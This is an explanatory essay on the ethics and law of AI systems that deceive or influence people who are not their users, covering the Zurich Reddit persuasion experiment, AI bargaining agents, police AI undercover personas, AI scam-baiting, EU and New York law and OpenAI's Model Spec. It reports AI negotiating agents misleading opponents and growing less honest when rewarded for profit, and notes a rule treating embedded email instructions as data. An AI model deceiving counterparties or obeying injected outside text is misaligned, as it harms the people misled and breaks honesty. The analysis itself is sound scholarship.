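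The researchers later apologized and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. The committee's advice wasn't legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university also said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers.

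### Could they have asked?

Most persuasion studies use paid volunteers who know they are being observed, and the researchers reasonably worried that people who consent in this way may behave differently from people arguing on their own time. But participants in the basic income study had agreed to take part in research, and they had four weeks to get used to the assistant before any persuasion began. The study of conspiracy beliefs warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, told them they were talking to an AI, and corrected the false claims before they left.

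The Zurich team could also have asked the moderators without alerting individual posters. The moderators said they often help researchers who approach them first. One commenter on Retraction Watch's story, citing the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested asking members whether they would accept deceptive research on the forum, without revealing the study's details. The commenter suspected that most members would have refused, but expecting them to refuse is a poor reason not to ask.

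### Would they have agreed?

When asking really is impossible, hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent. For example, doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would agree. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement and so can't bind anyone. Hypothetical consent is better understood as evidence of what a person wants, and this evidence is strongest when the person's wishes are obvious and the action is for their benefit.

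The Zurich experiment fails this test if we go by what the forum's members would actually have said. They had joined a forum that banned AI comments. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators as writing that people don't come there "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". Some members might not have minded, but the researchers couldn't tell which ones. The test would be too easy to pass if we went instead by what a perfectly rational and public-spirited member would have said. The researchers could have argued that such a member would have agreed because the research was valuable, and anyone who thinks a project is worthwhile can make the same argument.

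### Would it survive disclosure?

Another substitute is to check whether the influence would still work if its target knew about it. Kant proposed a related test for politics: an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only in secret. The late-night offer probably fails, because a seller who knew about the timing would wait until morning. A strong argument about teachers' pay should pass, since it is just as strong when a machine makes it.

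Some of the Zurich comments made arguments that didn't depend on who wrote them, and these might have persuaded people even if they had known the writer was an AI. But a story about surviving rape loses its force once the reader learns that the survivor doesn't exist. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, which could mean that readers would have stopped listening, or only that the moderators would have removed the comments.

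Influence can pass the test without respecting people's reasoning. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion with an AI, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less than those who believed it was a person, and were more persuaded as a result. Many people think that an AI's position is fixed, so arguing with it seems pointless. Disclosure can therefore make people easier to persuade. Nagging can also still work when it is disclosed, so the test is better at detecting trickery than pressure.

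### Could it be justified to each person?

Under T. M. Scanlon's theory, an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. Roughly, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection is weighed against the objections of other individuals, not against the sum of everyone's benefits.

A principle that allowed the Zurich experiment would let researchers secretly pose as trauma survivors whenever they judged the topic important and the risks low. Someone who had confided in an account run by the researchers could reasonably reject that principle, especially since the researchers could have done similar work with less deception. The university's remark that the risks were minimal doesn't answer this objection. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as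 protectors* (2025) that research participants have to be informed of even low risks, because they are providing a service.

The objection would be weaker if the comments had been written without false identities or profiles, and with the moderators' permission. The theory depends heavily on what counts as reasonable, and people will disagree about that. But it helps designers identify particular features of a system that could be changed. It also explains why self-driving cars may predict pedestrians' movements without asking, since a pedestrian who objected would be asking for a car that was more likely to hit other people.

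### Who can authorize it?

Some influence affects so many people that only a collective decision is practical. The fair public deliberation that Gabriel and colleagues recommend suits the problem of the two sisters, where individual choices leave everyone worse off. It also suits roads, where drivers accept many rules they never personally agreed to. But a majority can approve a system that treats a minority badly, so even a democratically approved system must be justified to the people who bear its burden.

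No public body authorized the Zurich experiment. A university ethics committee reviewed it, but that committee didn't represent Reddit's users. The forum's rules were the closest thing to a collective decision by the people affected. Moderators may not be elected, but members had joined and built up trust under those rules. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss regional research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that willfully breaking those rules was part of what made the study wrong, along with the deception.

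The university's ethics committee has since said it intends to coordinate with online communities before experiments. That is feasible for a forum with moderators and written rules. Pedestrians, loan applicants and people whose relatives sell their data have no moderators to consult, so a legislature or regulator would have to decide on their behalf.

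## What is owed to an adversary?

A fraudster would never agree to let someone interfere with the fraud, and a trick wouldn't work if the fraudster knew about it. A system that deceives fraudsters therefore fails most of the tests that can stand in for consent, yet few people would object to it. Some adversaries seem to have weaker claims than bystanders, but the reasons depend on the kind of adversary.

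An adversary can be a rival in a negotiation, lawsuit or market who is doing what the contest calls for. An adversary can also be an applicant who games a scoring rule, a suspect who evades the police, or an attacker or fraudster who is trying to do wrong. The table gives a rough answer for each, assuming the system has identified the person correctly.

| Adversary | What a system may do to them but not to a bystander | What it still may not do |
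|---|---|---|
| Rival within agreed rules | Set out to beat them, and bluff about how far it will go | Lie about facts they rely on |
| Person gaming a decision rule | Discount the gamed feature, or demand proof | Treat gaming as fraud |
| Suspect who evades | Watch them covertly and, with proper authority, deceive them | Punish them, or talk them into a crime |
| Attacker or fraudster | Block, mislead and expose them | Do more harm than stopping them requires |

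### Bluffing and the rules of the game

Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" is the best-known defense of hard tactics between rivals. Carr compared business to poker, where a player who pretends to hold good cards does nothing wrong. Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, takes Carr to mean that the ethics of business are essentially those of a game.

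The comparison depends on everyone knowing that bluffing may occur, as the Christian publisher Theology of Work points out. People know that a plea of not guilty may be a bluff. The case of Philippe Kahn, a software entrepreneur who wanted to advertise in *Byte* magazine on credit, is less clear. Kahn filled his office with hired extras so that the magazine's salesperson would think the company was thriving. The salesperson surely expected some bluffing, but probably didn't expect Kahn to hire people for it.

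Knowing that something may happen also isn't the same as agreeing to it. Travelers who know that pickpockets work in crowded stations haven't given them permission to steal. Carr also argued, according to the teaching outline *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, that people in business who refuse to use such tactics put themselves at a serious disadvantage. At most, this excuses the bluffs that someone needs. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, the AI agents that knew both sides' limits misled their opponents and still got the smaller share.

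In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum is skeptical of most such defenses. The book's test case is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for Louis XVI and later beheaded him. If Sanson's job had been enough to justify each execution, it would have justified killing anyone the government wanted dead. Applbaum concludes that roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. On this view, an AI agent that invents a rival bidder needs a better justification than that negotiators often do it. An ordinary bluff may have one, because a seller who says "this is my final offer" hasn't deceived a buyer who doesn't take it literally.

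The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society lets firms take each other's customers because competition tends to give people better goods at lower prices. In his view, firms may use tactics that serve this purpose, but shouldn't profit from market failures, for instance by hiding a defect from buyers, even if the law allows it.

Heath's test is the most useful of these for AI agents because it doesn't depend on what negotiators are used to. A purchasing agent passes it by finding a cheaper supplier. An agent that makes its offer when the piano seller is tired fails, because the price then depends partly on how tired she is. Bluffing about a limit is a closer call. It can make good deals fall through, but a rule requiring both sides to reveal their limits would be nearly impossible to enforce and would favor whoever broke it.

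### When one side doesn't know it faces an AI

Suppose the woman looking for a flat haggles by text with an AI that she takes to be a human letting agent. Carr's standard may seem to excuse the agency because she expects some bluffing, but she has chosen her tactics for a human opponent. She might appeal to the agent's sympathy, or hold out because she thinks the agent wants to go home.

A gap in skill is harder to object to. Good poker players don't have to warn their opponents how good they are, and a tenant can't complain that a letting agent has twenty years of experience. But online poker sites ban bots and software that advises a player during a hand. Their players accept more skilled opponents but don't accept playing against a computer. So Carr's poker analogy counts against an AI that hides that it is an AI.

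Telling the tenant that she faces an AI wouldn't make the contest even. She can't protect herself by making random offers, the way a penalty kicker can by choosing a side at random. She could use an AI of her own, if she can get one about as good as the agency's. If she can't, it matters what the agency's system predicts. She can expect it to know the local market. She probably doesn't expect it to infer from her browsing that her current lease ends on Friday, and ordinary haggling doesn't suggest that she has accepted such inferences.

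Even human negotiators follow different rules in different legal traditions, which Farnsworth (1995) compares in *Duties of Good Faith and Fair Dealing under the UNIDROIT Principles*. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, a party negotiates in bad faith if it doesn't intend to reach an agreement. Judges in common-law countries generally let each side bear the risk that the other will walk away. The Dutch Supreme Court requires each side to consider the other's reasonable interests, and a party that breaks off late enough may owe the profits the other side would have made.

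An AI agent could easily open fifty negotiations just to learn suppliers' prices. Some suppliers would see this as normal research and others as bad faith. An agent that deals across borders can't assume that the other side knows its rules.

### What lawyers owe the other side

Lawyers have long had to serve one side while dealing with the other. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their own, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to anyone. Lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts that would help the other side. According to the official comments, a statement about what price or settlement a client would accept is, by convention, usually not considered a statement of material fact.

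An AI agent that followed Rule 4.1 could sell the $15,000 car without revealing that the owner would take $12,000. It couldn't tell a buyer that the car had never been in an accident if it knew otherwise, or tell a customer that a valid refund had expired. The convention about prices would let it claim that the owner wouldn't go below $14,000, which is defensible between two lawyers who both discount such claims but much less so with a first-time buyer who takes them literally.

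Under Rule 4.3, a lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer may not imply neutrality and must try to correct any misunderstanding about whose side the lawyer is on. If the person's interests may conflict with the client's, the only legal advice the lawyer may give them is to get their own lawyer.

This rule matters more for AI agents than for lawyers, because most people who deal with a company's AI have nobody representing them. The letting agency's AI would have to make clear that it works for the agency, and it couldn't tell the tenant that a clause is standard and she needn't worry about it. A friendly assistant could easily break the rule, since people are used to chatbots that are there to help them.

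Lawyers work under pressures that an AI agent may not face. A lawyer who lies can lose their license, and there is often an opposing lawyer or judge who can catch the lie. Giving an AI agent lawyers' rules without any such check would leave out part of what makes those rules work.

The lawyer's duties are also stricter than what many people would ask of a system that fights crime. Police officers may tell suspects many lies that a lawyer may not. In 2002, the Colorado Supreme Court upheld discipline against Mark Pautler, a prosecutor who had posed as a public defender so that a man who had confessed to killing three women would surrender.

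### What wrongdoers lose

Someone who games a scoring rule usually hasn't done much wrong. An applicant who opens extra credit cards to raise a score hasn't broken a promise. The lender may give credit cards less weight or ask for proof of income, though even these defenses place a burden on honest applicants. But a forged payslip is a lie, so the lender may reject the application and report the forgery.

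People who attack or defraud others lose some of their claims without agreeing to, which philosophers call forfeiture. A burglar who grabs a homeowner isn't wronged if she pushes him away, because he forfeited his claim against being pushed when he grabbed her.

Forfeiture has limits. Necessity means defenders may not use a harmful method when a less harmful one would work as well. Proportionality means the harm they do may not be excessive compared with the harm they prevent. A bank's security system may feed an attacker fake account data, but it may not wipe the attacker's computer if blocking the connection would stop the attack. Wrongdoers also forfeit only the claims that are relevant to their wrong. Someone who sends scam emails still has a claim to medical privacy.

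How much an adversary forfeits may also depend on how responsible they are. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) studies "pig butchering" scams, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks before bringing up an investment. The paper cites evidence that victims of human trafficking do much of the labor behind these scams. Stopping a scammer who is working under threat is still permissible, because the target shouldn't have to suffer for the traffickers' crime. But that scammer has a stronger claim than a willing one to be stopped by the mildest method that works.

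Suspects are harder to fit into this account, because forfeiture depends on what a person has done, and the police have only evidence of that. An innocent person who runs from the police hasn't forfeited anything by looking guilty. The justification for watching or deceiving suspects must therefore be one that an innocent suspect could also accept, such as a fair procedure that requires good evidence and compensates people for mistakes.

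### When most of the flagged people are innocent

"Adversary" is usually a prediction too. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 are evaders. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 90 evaders and 495 of the 9,900 innocent people, so 495 of the 585 people it flags are innocent. In general, if a share r of the population are evaders, s is the share of evaders the detector catches and f is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged person is an evader is

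P(evader | flag) = rs / [rs + (1 − r)f]

which here is 15%. To be right about half the people it flags, the detector would have to lower its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%. Evaders who imitate ordinary people make this harder.

A system that treats everyone it flags as an adversary would burden 5.5 innocent people for each evader it catches. This might be acceptable if the burden is a second look at a form, but it would be very hard to justify if the system lies to people for weeks or freezes their money.

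A second test can help a lot. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, 81 evaders and about 25 innocent people will fail both, so 77% of those who fail both are evaders. But two tests that use similar data will often make the same mistakes, and then the second adds much less. It makes sense to match the response to the evidence, starting with steps that would be reasonable toward someone who is probably innocent.

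In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) investigates one such error, the arrest of an innocent man, which also cost him $45,000. According to Payne, the justice system failed him at nearly every step. People who are supposed to check a system's output can repeat its mistake instead.

### Undercover personas

American police departments have bought AI systems that deceive people before anyone has established that those people are adversaries. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported in 2025 that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, a product of New York company Massive Blue. Overwatch uses AI-generated personas to talk to people online and collect intelligence on them. Its targets included suspected traffickers, but also "college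 protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* (2025) reports that Overwatch first scans public social media for potential suspects. Such a search covers a huge number of people, very few of whom are traffickers, so the arithmetic of the 10,000 applies even more strongly. Overwatch's personas include a shy 14-year-old boy and a 25-year-old woman from Michigan whose parents came from Yemen. *AI Honeypots* also warns that a persona could ensnare a trafficking victim.

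Protesters shouldn't be on the list unless there is evidence of a crime. People don't forfeit anything by disagreeing with a government, and a protester who confides in a fake ally has much the same complaint as the Reddit users who confided in a fake survivor.

404 Media reported that Overwatch had led to no known arrests as of summer 2024. According to Criminal Legal News, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, had made none after six months of use and nearly half a million dollars, though the office was following a lead in an arson case. When a county supervisor asked how the program worked, the chief deputy declined to give details, citing trade secrets. Intelligence work can have benefits other than arrests, but proportionality requires some benefit to weigh against the deception, and officials can't judge that if the police won't tell them what the system does. A company was still offering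 AI personas to departments across the country in August 2026, according to WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026).

Stings that use AI only for the pictures have worked better. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes an officer near Detroit who set up a dating profile with an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy and wrote the messages herself. According to her affidavit, a man contacted the profile, learned that the boy was supposedly 15, and drove to meet him for sex. Police arrested the man when he arrived. In an earlier case, investigators used AI-generated images to catch a man distributing child sexual abuse material, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

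According to the affidavit, the man wrote first and continued after learning the boy's age, so most of the evidence against him came from his own choices. A decoy that waits to be contacted deceives far fewer innocent people than one that goes looking for suspects. Because the picture is AI-generated, police also don't have to use a photo of a real child. These cases don't show that an AI could safely run the conversation, because a persona rewarded for incriminating replies would have an incentive to push people toward them.

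### Wasting scammers' time

Scam-baiting is posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or get information. In *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025), a ChatGPT-based system emailed 2,638 addresses that scammers had used. The goal was to learn the details of the mule accounts scammers use to receive and move stolen money, and to pass the details to banks and the authorities.

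Over five months, 1,285 of the scammers replied and 466 revealed an account, or 17.7% of all those approached. The paper's headline rate of about 32% leaves out scammers who never answered. In half of the successful conversations, the scammer revealed an account within 3.3 days. A person reviewed every message before it went out. The success rate was 17.8% during the 120 days when operators sent the model's messages unedited, and 17.3% during another 34 days when they could change them.

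This is much better evidence than exists for the police personas, though Siadati works for Cybera, an anti-scam company. The results count accounts revealed, not accounts closed or money saved.

The addresses came from spam traps and other scam-baiting platforms, so there was already good evidence against whoever was using them. CHATTERBOX, Spokoyny and colleagues' system, is more cautious. It creates social media accounts for fictional people and waits for strangers to write. A human then checks that the conversation looks like a scam. This check protects people who greet strangers online only because they are lonely, and who could otherwise spend weeks talking to someone who doesn't exist.

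Scammers also have to predict who is an adversary. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) model a scammer who watches for signs that a target is a baiter posing as a victim, and assume that real victims send a suspicious message 5% of the time and baiters 30%. If 5% of targets are baiters, someone who sends one suspicious message is 76% likely to be a real victim. If 30% are baiters, that falls to 28%, and the scammer has more reason to give up.

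In their simulations, scamming became unprofitable once 55% to 60% of the scammer's contacts were baiters. But baiters collected the most account details at about 45%, with 81 disclosures per 1,000 contacts. Above that share, scammers abandoned so many conversations that fewer baiters learned account details. Someone who wants to stop scams would therefore deploy more baiters than someone who wants information. The payoffs and probabilities were invented, so the simulations show that the two goals can conflict but don't establish how many baiters are needed in practice. Making fake victims outnumber real ones would also take an enormous deployment.

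When scammers' ability to spot baiters was at the model's baseline, the share of baiters who obtained an account rose from 23% to 52% as they imitated real victims more closely. Pushing openly for account details worked well against unobservant scammers but lost most of its advantage once scammers became slightly better at spotting baiters.

Deceiving a scammer to protect other people is clearly proportionate when the scammer loses only time. It is less clearly so when the person typing is a trafficking victim, who could suffer for failing to bring in money. That possibility is a reason to try to get an account closed rather than keep someone talking for its own sake.

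Closing accounts can hurt other people, though. Satyam and colleagues note that mule accounts often belong to people recruited through job offers or romance scams who don't know they are helping scammers. An account that receives stolen money looks to the bank like an adversary's, but its owner may be another victim, who needs a quick way to explain this before the rent is due.

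## What do law and developers' rules require today?

If a bank's software freezes an account because stolen money passed through it, and no person took part in the decision, European data protection law usually lets the account's owner demand that a person review the decision. The owner doesn't have to be a user of the software, and most current rules on how AI systems treat people also cover non-users. These rules leave people out mainly because they apply only under certain conditions, such as a minimum amount of harm or a direct exchange with the system.

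| Rule | Whom it protects | What triggers it | Must they be a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Anyone who suffers significant harm | Manipulation that distorts someone's decision | No |
| EU limit on crime prediction | People whom a system assesses | A risk assessment based solely on profiling or personality | No |
| EU duty to disclose AI | People who deal with the system directly | Direct interaction | No |
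| EU right to an explanation | People who face a harmful decision | A significant decision based on a high-risk system | No |
| EU data protection rights | People whose data a company uses | Profiling, or a significant automated decision | No |
| New York's pricing law | Consumers | A price set with their personal data | No, but they must be a customer |
| Agency law | People who deal with an agent | A deal on a principal's behalf | No |
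| Fiduciary proposals | The user | Acting for the user | Yes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Users, and others to a lesser extent | Any use of the model | No |

### Manipulation that harms someone else

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Prohibited AI Practices* gives the current text of the ban, which is in Article 5. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

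1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the ban, the harm can fall on the person influenced or on somebody else. Suppose a woman manages her elderly father's savings, and an AI agent deceives her into buying worthless bonds with them. The father never dealt with the agent, but his loss counts. The ban applies only if the system manipulated somebody, however. An assistant that pushes a box into a hallway can shut a bystander in without distorting anyone's decision, so the ban doesn't cover it.

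The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. The Commission specifically includes systems that learn manipulative techniques during training, which could have happened to the AI bargainers that became less honest when researchers rewarded them for profit.

The fourth condition excludes many milder cases. The Commission's definition of manipulation includes exploiting "situational factors" that make people more susceptible, which seems to describe the agent that waits until the piano seller is tired. But she got a fair price, so she can't point to significant harm. A customer who gives up a small refund because an agent lied probably can't either, though European consumer law separately bans misleading statements by traders. Someone who goes without medical treatment after a lie about their insurance has a much stronger case. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but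 only if these are due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, and significant harm is likely.

Anyone affected can complain to a national authority, which can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Compensation for victims depends on other laws.

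### People whom a system predicts or depicts

Article 5 also protects some people whom a system doesn't influence. It bans using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime, as a risk score built from a man's age, address and friends would do. The person doesn't have to show any harm. The ban doesn't cover tools that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime using objective facts linked to that crime, such as software that helps detectives compare footage of a particular burglary.

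Because this ban includes the word "solely", it doesn't limit how many innocent people a detector can flag if the detector uses real evidence. Such a detector can still flag far more innocent people than guilty ones.

Since December 2, 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to use AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, even if that person has never used the system. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, which took effect in July and added this ban. Companies also may not sell a system designed to make such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. Consent is easier to require here than for most kinds of influence, because each image shows a particular person whom its maker could have asked.

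### Disclosing that it is an AI

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies must design AI systems so that the people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. This duty began on August 2, 2026. In guidelines published two weeks earlier, the European Commission (2026) applied the duty to agents that negotiate, handle correspondence or buy things for someone. According to the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

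The letting agency's AI would have to tell the prospective tenant both of these things, and the agent buying the piano would have to tell the seller. Neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "assistant" would be enough. The AI would also have to disclose what it is if the person asked or seemed likely to be confused. But Article 50 wouldn't require either agent to reveal what it had predicted about the person it was dealing with.

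The requirement to identify the principal is the Commission's interpretation and goes further than Article 50's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) points out that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. Breaking Article 50 itself can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover.

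Several kinds of system fall outside the duty:

- recommendation algorithms and software that scores people in the background, because people don't interact with them directly
- AI-written messages that a human properly reviews and sends
- systems whose artificial nature is obvious, with almost no room for doubt
- systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime, with safeguards for other people's rights

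The last exception covers undercover AI agents. A European police force could therefore run personas like Overwatch's without disclosing that they are AI, but only under a law that specifies the purposes and circumstances and protects third parties. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must disclose that it is an AI.

Systems built and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the one on Reddit might qualify for this exemption if researchers ran it in the EU, although data protection law and research ethics rules would still apply.

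It is less clear whether a self-driving car "interacts" with the drivers around it. The Commission counts exchanges of physical actions as interaction, but its examples are mostly chatbots, voice assistants and robots.

### Explanations and objections

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and is based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That list includes most credit scoring, so a rejected loan applicant may be able to find out why the lender said no. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the right still applies if a human made the final decision, and that the organization using the system, not the developer, owes the explanation.

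Applicants probably can't use this right yet. It formally applies from August 2, 2026, and the July amendments didn't change that date. But they postponed until December 2, 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and it is hard to see which systems the right could cover before then.

Even after that date, the Act will generally exempt high-risk systems already in use, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender could avoid the duty for years by keeping its old model, though it isn't clear whether regular retraining would count as a significant change.

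Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, allows a company to make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract requires them, the law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their side, and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. So a lender doesn't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee routinely follow the score.

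Article 21 also covers predictions that lead to no decision. Companies often profile people without consent because the GDPR lets them process data for their own "legitimate interests". People can object on grounds related to their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh theirs. People can object to profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company must stop. The woman whose pregnancy a store inferred from her shopping could use this right to end the profiling behind its advertisements.

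This is a right to opt out, so the profiling can begin before a person objects, and people can object only if they know about it. The right isn't available when the company relies on a contract or consent. But it avoids the problem of asking everyone in advance, and people can use it even if they have never used the system or suffered a loss.

### Personalized prices in New York

New York State has a narrower rule about pricing, a common use of prediction. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The National Retail Federation challenged the law as unconstitutional. Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case, reasoning in part that the notice is factual and only requires retailers to disclose what they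 do.

The notice doesn't tell shoppers which data the business used, or whether they are paying more than other people. According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), the law has several exemptions, including one for financial institutions covered by federal privacy law, so it won't help many people whose lender uses their data to set their interest rate. The law also protects only consumers. If an agent used the piano seller's old messages to decide how little to offer her, it would be setting a price with her data, but the law wouldn't protect her because she is the seller.

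New York's attorney general enforces the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act and must send a cease-and-desist letter before taking further action. Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,000 per violation. The main reported step against a particular company came on January 8, 2026, when the attorney general wrote to Instacart, the grocery delivery platform. According to Duane Morris' *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026), the attorney general asked for information about reports that shoppers were seeing substantially different prices. LexBlog adds that the attorney general questioned whether Instacart's disclosures were clear and conspicuous enough.

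Legislators have since moved from requiring disclosure toward banning personalized pricing. In June 2026 the New York State legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban businesses from using personal data to set individual prices. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). New York City's council passed its own ban on November 12, by 44 votes to 5, as Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. The city's ban allows genuine discounts, such as those for students and veterans.

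Courts may still limit these laws. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) describes a federal ruling that blocked part of New York's separate law on algorithms that set rents.

### What agency law gives the other side

Agency law has always involved three parties: the principal, the agent who acts on the principal's behalf, and the third party who deals with the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that computer scientists have concentrated on the first two and neglected the third.

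An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked, plus whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. For example, someone told to send a document overnight may choose the courier. Riedl and Desai explain that if the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

Agency law usually protects a third party who doesn't know about a limit on an agent's authority. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the third party may rely on the agent's authority if the principal's own conduct makes it reasonable to believe the agent has it. Suppose a company has its AI agent order supplies under the company's name, with a secret limit of $10,000 per order, and the agent orders $12,000 worth. If courts applied the ordinary rule, the company would have to honor the order. It could normally recover the excess from a human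 agent, but software has no money and can't be sued, so the company would have to absorb the loss or try to recover it from the developer.

If the supplier had good reason to doubt the agent's authority, the company might not have to honor the order. The supplier can sometimes recover its loss from a human agent who claimed authority they didn't have, but it can't recover from an AI agent. It might then have to bear the loss unless the developer or the company is liable on some other ground.

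Undisclosed principals are a bigger problem when the agent is an AI. Riedl and Desai point out that people need to know about a principal to decide whether to do business with it. Disclosure also helps put liability on the right party in a dispute. A human agent who hides the principal's existence generally becomes a party to the contract, so the other side has at least one person to hold responsible. If the agent is software and its principal is undisclosed, the other side may have no one it can identify.

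Courts might not treat software as an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control, and Riedl and Desai note that software doesn't agree to this. But people can sometimes win compensation on other grounds. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounted fares. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

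Agency law mostly settles who is bound by a deal and who pays when something goes wrong. It doesn't require an agent to get the third party a good deal.

### Duties that run to the user

An agent owes a duty of loyalty only to its principal, the person it acts for. Riedl and Desai worry about a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company that runs the agent has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a fiduciary duty, a duty to put another person's interests first.

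Fiduciary proposals for AI are meant to solve this kind of problem. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect people's data should owe those people duties similar to a doctor's or a lawyer's, and later proposals extend the idea to AI assistants. These duties would address a real gap in incentives by protecting users from the companies behind their assistants, but they would do little for anyone else.

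Duties of loyalty could even make an agent harder on outsiders. A purely loyal agent wouldn't pay a piano seller $450 if it predicted that she would take $400, unless its user wanted it to be generous. Other rules limit what human fiduciaries, such as lawyers, may do for their clients. Riedl and Desai likewise hold that a principal's authority never overrides the law, and they propose that developers include disclosure to third parties in what they mean by an honest and harmless AI.

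### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level instructions, then those of developers who build products on the models, and then those of users. Emails, web pages and other outside text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

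An AI purchasing agent should therefore treat a supplier's email telling it to raise its offer as information, not an instruction. This protects users from outsiders who try to hijack their agents. But it also means that a bystander who asks an agent to stop blocking a shared calendar has no more authority than the supplier.

Third parties' interests can still affect what a model does. Under the spec, a model taking actions should favor approaches that are minimally disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users". The model can also consider third parties' likely preferences when interpreting an instruction. For example, if a manager asks it to move a team meeting to Tuesday, it could infer that the team would not want to meet at 6 a.m. OpenAI also commits not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, whether or not the people affected are users.

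Oddly, the spec can give a counterparty different authority depending on how she contacts a company's AI, even though her relationship to the company is the same. Its definition of a user includes anyone who uses a product built on OpenAI's models, such as a customer talking to a shop's service chatbot. If the prospective tenant bargained with the letting agency's AI in a chat window, she would have a user's authority, though the agency's instructions would outrank hers. If she emailed the same AI, her message could count as outside text with no authority.

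OpenAI separately forbids people to use its agent to mislead others. The rule protects anyone the agent might deceive, and it is broader than the EU's ban in that it doesn't require significant harm. OpenAI's models seem able to follow such a rule, since GPT-5.5 never lied to customers on KnownLieBench, even when instructed to.

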